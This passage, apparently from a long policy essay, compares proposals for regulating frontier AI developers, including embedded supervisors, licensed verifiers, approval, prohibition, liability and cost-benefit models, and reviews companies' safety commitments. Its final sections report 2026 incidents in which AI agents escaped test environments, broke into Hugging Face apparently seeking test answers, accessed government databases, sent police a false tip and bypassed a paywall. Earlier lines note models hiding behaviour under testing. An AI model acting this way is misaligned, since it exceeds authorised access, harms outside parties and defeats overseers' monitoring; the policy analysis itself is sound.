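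Amodei also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The case for delay thus depends on how companies would use the time.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

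In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing AI development. This is a good objection to letting companies agree on a pace among themselves, and a reason to give the decision to a public body, as most of the proposals below would do.

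### What the proposals would require

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Who judges its precautions | What happens if they are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-style supervision | Admit permanent examiners, who follow its work from training onwards | A government agency | The agency orders changes or stops an activity |
| Licensed private verifiers | Undergo regular outside assessment | A private body with a government licence | The verifier reports the problem, and officials act if the law lets them |
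| Government approval | Prove a model is safe enough before releasing it or, in some versions, before training it | A regulator | The regulator refuses permission |
| Prohibition | Refrain from building superintelligence | The legislature or the parties to a treaty | The ban applies whatever the precautions |

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A law could combine several of these proposals, for example by having private verifiers test a model and a regulator decide whether it can be released.

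### Bank-style supervision

Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. The main advantage is continuous access. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test inside OpenAI, so an inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

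But an embedded evaluator lacks a bank examiner's authority. In interviews with CNBC, summarised in Chinese by *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), the banking law scholar Julie Andersen Hill said supervisors can limit a large American bank's growth, force changes in its management, order it to stop an activity and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thinks that if the company also chooses them, limits what they see and can ignore their findings, they will look much like an internal compliance department.

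Albert Ziegler, whose team at the cybersecurity company XBOW evaluates unreleased models from several developers, told CNBC that the team has no veto. It can document a risk that a developer missed and make sure the developer knows about it when deciding. That is useful, but it leaves the developer at grade 1 on the scale of oversight.

In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argues that Congress should create an AI supervision office whose staff would work inside each frontier developer from the early stages of a model's design. Like bank supervisors, they would judge how well managers control risk, not just check paperwork, and could compel the company to correct failings.

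Hughes would also borrow the stress test from banking. Each year the US Federal Reserve makes the largest banks show that they could survive a severe recession, and it keeps the details of the scenario secret so that the banks can't rehearse. An AI developer might have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had gained control of a power grid or a payment network, in a scenario they had not seen before. The test would cover the company's ability to respond as well as the model's behaviour.

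Hill and Hughes both acknowledge that bank supervision has a mixed record. Supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, sometimes after identifying the danger, and critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. Hughes proposes moving chief examiners between companies every three years, as he considers the five-year limit at one federal banking agency too long for AI. Rotation reduces the risk that examiners grow friendly with a company's managers, but it also removes them just as they come to understand the company's systems.

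Koonin objects that an AI developer, unlike a bank, could move abroad. One reply is that governments created the constraints that keep banks from leaving and could create similar ones for AI developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting access to advanced chips, so that a developer that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips it needed to train a frontier model.

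Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that controlling the supply of AI chips would be easier than controlling nuclear equipment. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government can also regulate a company based abroad if it sells to customers in that government's territory, as the EU does.

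These replies work against a company that needs many chips or wants to sell to American and European customers, but not against a state that makes its own chips. Belfield also acknowledges that his proposals would be much less effective if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for huge concentrations of computing.

### Licensed private verifiers

People who favour private verifiers worry that a government agency would fall behind the technology. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because the bill sets a public standard, adequate control of catastrophic risk, without prescribing how to test for it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work. Under the bill, licensed verifiers would compete to develop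 better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable in practice.

The arrangement also solves a staffing problem, because a verifier can pay its experts more than a government department can. It can also change a test without waiting for a new regulation. But a developer that chooses its own verifier may prefer a lenient one. Revoking bad verifiers' licences would help if their failures came to light, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could work for years without one. The government would need to judge verifiers by smaller failures, such as when a model escapes from a test environment and the verifier should have anticipated it.

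Advocates of government approval object that a verifier's bad report does not have to stop anything. Fathom itself wants the bill to let officials require a company to close a gap in its precautions before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Approval before release or training

Amodei proposed a government power to block AI releases in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, three months before he called for a slower pace of AI development. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. A qualified outside body would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be officials or private organisations authorised by the government. The government could then block or reverse a release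 if the risk was unacceptable.

Belfield would eventually have the regulator decide before training as well. At first, companies would have to notify the government of large training runs. Later, they would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, they might need the regulator's approval before starting a run, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

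Requiring approval before training would cover cases where a model is stolen or used internally before release, which approval at release misses. However, the regulator would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. Belfield accepts that developers often learn of a capability only after training, so he relies on the amount of computing power as a warning sign.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the most demanding version in Congress. Her National AI Charter Act, still a framework without bill text, would license companies as well as their products. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and would have to renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities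 before release.

Her framework goes well beyond safety. Chartered companies would have to stay out of search and social media, recognise unions, and give workers and the public seats on their boards. Someone could accept the case for testing and still reject all of these requirements. Having Congress vote on each large company's charter would also invite the political favouritism that Amodei wants safeguards against.

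The best-known precedent for approval is medicine. In the United States a drug company has to run trials and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. The rule produces evidence that might not otherwise exist, because a company has little commercial reason to pay for a trial that could show its product is useless or harmful. It also puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which has to wait if the evidence is inconclusive.

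Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) identifies several problems with regulating AI like drugs. A drug is a defined substance, but it is hard to say what the regulated product is when a developer keeps changing a model and other companies build on it. Trials can estimate a drug's known side effects, whereas people disagree about what harms a frontier model might cause. Some of those harms could also spread from one system to others. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing and experience with other AI rules could reduce these difficulties. The difficulties are therefore reasons to be cautious about simply copying the FDA, but they don't rule out requiring approval.

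Slow approval is another problem. Amodei writes in his essay that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through regulation, which he considers too slow even for drugs. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, calls a proposed AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in long lines for approval while China accepted no such limits (Fortune, 2026).

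In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes that removing safeguards gives a country a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that fast, he argues, a country gives up its safeguards for an advantage of a few months. The same figures also weaken the case for requiring approval, because a regulator that holds back an American model gains little time if a foreign one soon has the same capabilities.

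The US government has already intervened in releases by American companies, even though no law requires its approval. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Mythos and Fable entirely for several weeks after the June export control directive. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers after officials identified capabilities like those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions. A statute could add published standards and a right of appeal, which would be valuable even to companies that dislike regulation.

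Supporters of a ban object that approval assumes someone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A model may recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do, which an aircraft can't. The regulator might also be unable to learn from accidents. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers corrected the faults, but that method fails if the first serious accident with a superintelligent system is one from which people can't recover.

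### Prohibition

These doubts lead some people to oppose building superintelligence for now. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, introduced an open letter that had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. The signatories want a ban until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would put a similar idea into American law.

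A national ban would leave other countries free to continue, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has drafted a treaty. It would limit the computing power used in training, require monitoring of large collections of AI chips, and restrict research that makes dangerous systems easier to build. Nobody can directly measure superintelligence before it exists, so the treaty has to use computing power as a proxy, which has the weaknesses that Ball and Ramakrishnan identified. The limits would also have to be low enough to catch efficient training methods, so they would restrict some harmless work.

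Amodei (2026) argues in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks a stop might let authoritarian states build the technology first and would deny people its benefits, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Dario Amodei favors legal limits on the speed of AI development, alongside risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. As a first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström, who advocates stopping, had already compared AI development to driving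 through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's first essay seemed to him to propose slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading the second he revised the proposed speed to 85.

Two weeks is short, but legislators could lengthen a waiting period if evaluators found they needed more time. Häggström would reply that nobody knows how far away the edge is. This disagreement is as much about engineering as about policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to believe good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since Anthropic's strategy would otherwise make no sense. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practice far from adequate.

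A conditional pause is a possible compromise. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the early debate over frontier regulation, describes a scheme in which developers test for dangerous capabilities, pause certain work if they find them, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper describes several versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. The scheme avoids banning a technology before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. But it depends on tests detecting the danger in time, so it doesn't answer the main argument for prohibition.

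### Weak rules as a first step

Supporters of strict oversight disagree about whether to back disclosure laws in the meantime. One argument in favour is that a government can't license companies it doesn't know about or judge safety tests that its staff can't read. Officials learn from registration who is training large models. Incident reports and whistleblower protections give them evidence, and a small testing body gives them trained people. Belfield's plan relies on oversight growing in this way, from notification to risk assessment and then approval.

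Amodei says his own views changed in a similar way. In 2023 and 2024 he thought strict rules would probably target the wrong risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws as a way to gather evidence for better ones. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation. In at least this case, supporting a weak rule did not prevent later support for a stronger one.

The opposing argument is that legislators have limited time and patience. After passing a disclosure law, they may feel they have dealt with AI, and companies can tell them to wait and see how it works. Advocates who spend a year on a weak bill also can't spend that year on a stronger one. This drawback is small when no stronger bill is competing for votes, but much larger when a legislature is choosing between two versions of the same bill.

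The evidence doesn't settle the question. Psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to accept a large one, and a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results. Those experiments tested individuals, so they are weak evidence about legislatures. California passed SB 53 without requiring outside evaluation, and fourteen months later its officials recommended independent verification and shutdown powers. The disclosure law may have made these recommendations more likely, but the summer's incidents could have led to them without it.

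A weak law is most clearly harmful when it blocks stronger ones. A federal disclosure law that displaced state rules could cancel the outside audits in Illinois and stop California from adopting its own. Anthropic's legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, therefore opposes federal preemption of state safety law unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the framework. In November, Amodei took a firmer position, saying that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

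## Weighing too little regulation against too much

Too little regulation exposes people to accidents that a rule would have prevented, while too much deprives them of useful technology and makes them little safer. Economists have studied when each mistake is likely to be worse, but much of the theory predates frontier models and deals with ordinary hazards such as traffic and pollution.

### Rules in advance or damages afterwards

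A government can tell a company in advance what precautions to take, or it can let the company choose and make it pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

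Companies usually know more than regulators about the risks of their products, which favours liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use that knowledge, while a regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that a uniform standard makes safer companies spend too much on precautions and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. Frontier developers know their models better than officials do, but the United States has only five to ten of them, so examiners could get to know each one, which they couldn't do with thousands of factories. Officials may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal its weights.

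Ability to pay matters because a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Ideally, a company would weigh the cost of precautions against the full harm, h. In Shavell's model, a company that faces only lawsuits weighs it against q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the value of the company's assets. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the company has $100 billion in assets, and the chance of a lawsuit is one in two. The company will then take only as much care as if the harm were $50 billion, a twentieth of the true figure.

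Those numbers are invented, but the problem also applies to AI. A developer enters the FRONTIER Act's top tier with revenue of $5 billion over 36 months, while Amodei fears that misbehaving agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Insurance would help only if insurers could see how careful developers were and charge careless ones more. Otherwise, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), full insurance weakens the incentive to take care. An AI insurer would therefore need much the same access and expertise as an outside auditor.

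A lawsuit depends on tracing the harm to its source. California could sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents because the state knew whose agents they were. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model it was. Courts can compensate for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one culprit in four pays, quadruple damages restore the incentive to prevent harm. But raising damages does not further deter a company that couldn't pay even the ordinary amount.

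Negligence, the usual rule in accident law, has another weakness when the danger comes from research. A company pays for harm only if it took less care than the courts require, so a careful company has no reason to do less of an activity that remains dangerous. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find hard to include in the standard of care. Strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was, would give a developer a reason to do less dangerous research, but courts mainly reserve it for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

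The cost of administering liability or regulation is unlikely to settle the choice between them, because there are so few developers to inspect. Liability costs little until an accident happens, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Companies that cause catastrophic harm may lack the assets to pay for it or may never be sued, and these are strong reasons to set rules in advance. For a hacked website, liability may be enough. Shavell finds that a government should generally use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. But if companies' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability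 adds nothing and the government has to rely on regulation alone.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, is more favourable to liability. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, he finds that measures taken after harm occurs, particularly liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. This finding is compatible with Shavell's argument if the company can pay for the harm in those scenarios.

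### A break-even test

Suppose a legislature is considering a particular rule. The rule pays for itself if

p × r × H > C

where p is the yearly chance of the harm, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, H is the size of the harm, and C is the rule's full yearly cost, including whatever people lose through delay.

The numbers in this example are all invented. A harm would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. A rule that removes 20 per cent of that risk is worth 0.001 × 0.2 × $1 trillion, or $0.2 billion a year. If five companies each spend $30 million a year on compliance, the rule costs $0.15 billion, slightly less than it is worth. If it also delays new models at a cost of $5 billion a year, it costs about 26 times what it is worth. The yearly chance of the harm would have to be about 2.6 per cent to justify both costs.

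Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Yearly chance at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| None (compliance and delay both included) | 2.58% |
| Compliance costs twice as much | 2.65% |
| The rule causes no delay | 0.075% |
| The rule removes 50% of the risk | 1.03% |
| The rule removes 2% of the risk | 26% |
| The harm is $10 trillion | 0.26% |

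Delay makes up 97 per cent of the cost, so compliance hardly matters. Legislators should worry more about whether a rule delays useful models than about the paperwork companies may complain about. An audit may cause almost no delay if the company can keep working during it. Approval before release usually causes some, and a later section covers researchers' measurements of such costs.

The main uncertainty on the other side of the calculation is the chance of the harm, since estimates differ by orders of magnitude. At 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, so even a rule that removed the whole risk would not justify a $5 billion delay. At 1 per cent, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. If an audit removed 20 per cent of that risk without delay, approval would have to remove at least 70 per cent to justify its $5 billion delay.

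A rule could also increase the risk, making the share of risk removed negative. This would happen if it kept a model from people who would have used it to repair software, or if it moved dangerous work to a country with no rules. Such a rule would not be worth adopting however little it cost.

The size of the harm depends on what a legislature is trying to prevent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, a $1 trillion harm is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The deaths of all roughly 340 million Americans would be a $3.4 quadrillion harm, and the rule in the example would break even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 130,000. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about a rule if only one of them counts human extinction as a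 possible outcome.

When the possible harm is catastrophic, almost any rule looks worthwhile if it reduces the risk even slightly. The case for a rule then depends on whether it reduces the risk at all, and the size of the harm is not evidence that it does.

Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when, he wrote in an earlier draft, the country effectively gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing AI risk would be justified.

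His result doesn't depend on giving any weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. But both arguments are about spending, and a government could spend the money on safety research or vaccines without regulating developers.

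### What irreversibility and learning add

The break-even test treats the decision as final, but governments can often wait, learn more and change course. That makes caution more attractive when harm is hard to undo and waiting will reveal more about it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be disastrous. If it is, the damage is proportional to its capabilities, and some of the industries using it can't switch back. People learn about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely to come.

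In the paper's numerical example, the technology starts with a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Half the industries using the technology when disaster strikes can't give it up, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent.

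Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, odd as that seems. It means more damage if things go wrong, and it puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, however, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax that differs between industries, or a temporary ban in the industries where the technology could do the most harm. These are rules on the use of AI, so they are closer to what Koonin accepts than to a licence for developers. The model doesn't cover an agent that escapes during testing, before any industry has adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, which depend on quantities nobody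 knows well.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that people learn just by waiting. If harms come to light only when people use a technology, they learn nothing by delaying. To illustrate his two-period model with invented numbers, suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 3, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, people should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below about 33 per cent. If they can try it and give it up when it does harm, that threshold rises to about 49 per cent.

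If people can't give up AI once they've adopted it, there is again a reason for caution. With the same numbers and a chance of exactly one in three, the best first step is to adopt AI fully if they can reverse the decision, but only halfway if they can't.

The case for releasing a model early depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when customers report problems, so it has some reason to release early and learn from the model's use. The case for publishing the weights early is much weaker, because the company can't take them back. Even a model that the company can withdraw may do permanent harm before then, for example by helping someone make a new pathogen.

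Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers the extreme case, in which AI could either make people much richer or kill everyone. He supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 or 2 per cent risk of extinction, though he says he made up the risk figures. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the growth rate divided by the risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States this value is about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

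At a 2 per cent risk, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, so people should stop using AI immediately. At 1 per cent, the ratio is 10, so they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

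| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With a coefficient of 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Since nobody can measure the risk that precisely, the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it. It also assumes that there would be no growth without AI, which exaggerates what people lose by stopping, and that waiting can't make AI safer.

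Jones finds that longer lives are one benefit of AI that could justify taking larger risks. If AI led to treatments that lengthened people's lives, it would save lives as well as endanger them. As people get richer, extra years of life don't lose value in the way extra income does.

### Who has to prove what

These formulas aren't useful to a legislature that can't estimate their inputs. The legislature then has to decide who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A law that requires approval puts the burden on the developer, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would put it on the secretary of commerce.

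People who want strong evidence before regulation argue that governments shouldn't restrict a useful technology based on speculative estimates. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They add that calls for evidence-based policy helped delay regulation and protect industries in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

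The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. The US surgeon general published a report linking smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, and waiting won't quickly produce comparable evidence. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.1 per cent, the chance of a decade without one would be 99 per cent; at 2.6 per cent a year, it would still be 77 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore give a legislature little evidence about whether the rule in the earlier example was worth its cost.

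Smaller failures are more informative because they happen more often. If developers have to report every escape from a test environment, officials can see whether escapes are becoming rarer or more serious. Casper and colleagues want regulation to aim first at making AI risks easier to identify, study and debate. They set out 15 goals for this and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more.

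In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, took the related position that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Sceptics of licensing largely agree with this. The remaining dispute is about what to do until that evidence is available.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build their capacity to regulate now, before it is too late to govern the technology effectively. If the danger turns out to be small, a government that trained inspectors early has lost only their salaries. But trained inspectors don't prevent an accident by themselves, so this is a reason to prepare, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the danger is already here.

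The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that forbidding something until it is proven safe also creates risks, so a principle of avoiding all risk would rule out the precaution too. Patients can die while they wait for a new medicine, and strict nuclear licensing can keep coal plants running. Delaying an AI model could likewise leave a hospital with software flaws that the model would have found. Sunstein's objection shows that caution can cause harm, but it doesn't show that the harm from delay is as large as the harm from an accident.

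How much evidence a government should require therefore depends on the rule it is considering. In the invented example, adding the delay to the compliance costs made the break-even chance about 34 times higher. A legislator can, without contradiction, accept fairly weak evidence for requiring incident reports and demand much stronger evidence for requiring approval before release.

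## How AI developers have behaved under voluntary commitments and disclosure laws

The largest AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and California's SB 53 has applied to them since January 2026. Their conduct is the most direct evidence of how grades 1 and 2 work in practice.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated, including promises to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on their models' limits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers, agreed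 on about three-quarters and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps the companies sell them. Eleven scored zero on the security of model weights, and the average score was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but with 11 zeros and no full marks the average can't exceed about 21 per cent.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government's testers examine their models directly.

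A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored higher because the commitments already suited the way they worked. The researchers mainly blame the design of the commitments, because the White House never set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

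### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Twenty companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Although anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

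Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could have done much better by adopting practices that others already had.

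The vagueness of the frameworks is a bigger problem for a regulator than their low scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They scored only the documents, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

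### The promise to pause

The pledge to stop work was potentially the most expensive part of the Seoul promise. In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

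The prisoner's dilemma would predict this. A company that stops alone loses more as its rivals get closer, so it has the strongest motive to drop the pledge just when the models are becoming dangerous. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework in the 2025 study and still dropped its pledge, which suggests that choosing conscientious companies would not solve the problem. Anthropic did change the policy openly, which is better than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it requires developers to follow their frameworks but lets them decide what the frameworks contain.

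The Index also grades companies. Seven reviewers assessed nine of them on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade in any category was a B+, for sharing information. Every company scored below a C on preventing existential catastrophe.

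These grades are informed opinion. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, its panel includes the founders of two advocacy groups, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. The changes in ranking still illustrate how heavily a company's conduct depends on who runs it when the law requires little. Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both are American companies under the same laws.

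The French developer Mistral came last, despite the European Union's stricter rules. This is weak evidence against regulation, because the Commission couldn't enforce its rules on these models until August, two months after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced the safeguards on the main one, an internal research model. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

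Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared related to such tests. The damage was small, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI said on 21 July that the attacker was its own system, and it published a fuller account on 26 August. OpenAI's first announcement came eight days after the recorded activity ended, within the 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting a critical incident.

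OpenAI was much worse at noticing the attack than at announcing it. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways its researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An outside examiner could have asked about its monitoring before July, though nobody can know whether the company would have acted on the answer.

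### The incidents that came to light afterwards

Later in July, Anthropic said that its models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Meta has reported a similar problem. More cases followed in the autumn, and four advocacy groups listed several of them when they sued five developers on 12 November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* covers the incidents involving American government websites.

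| Public by | Developer | What its agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | OpenAI | Tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library |
| 23 September | OpenAI | Gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database |
| Late September | OpenAI | Interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau |
| 12 October | Anthropic | Sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder |
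| 25 October | Anthropic | Got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data |

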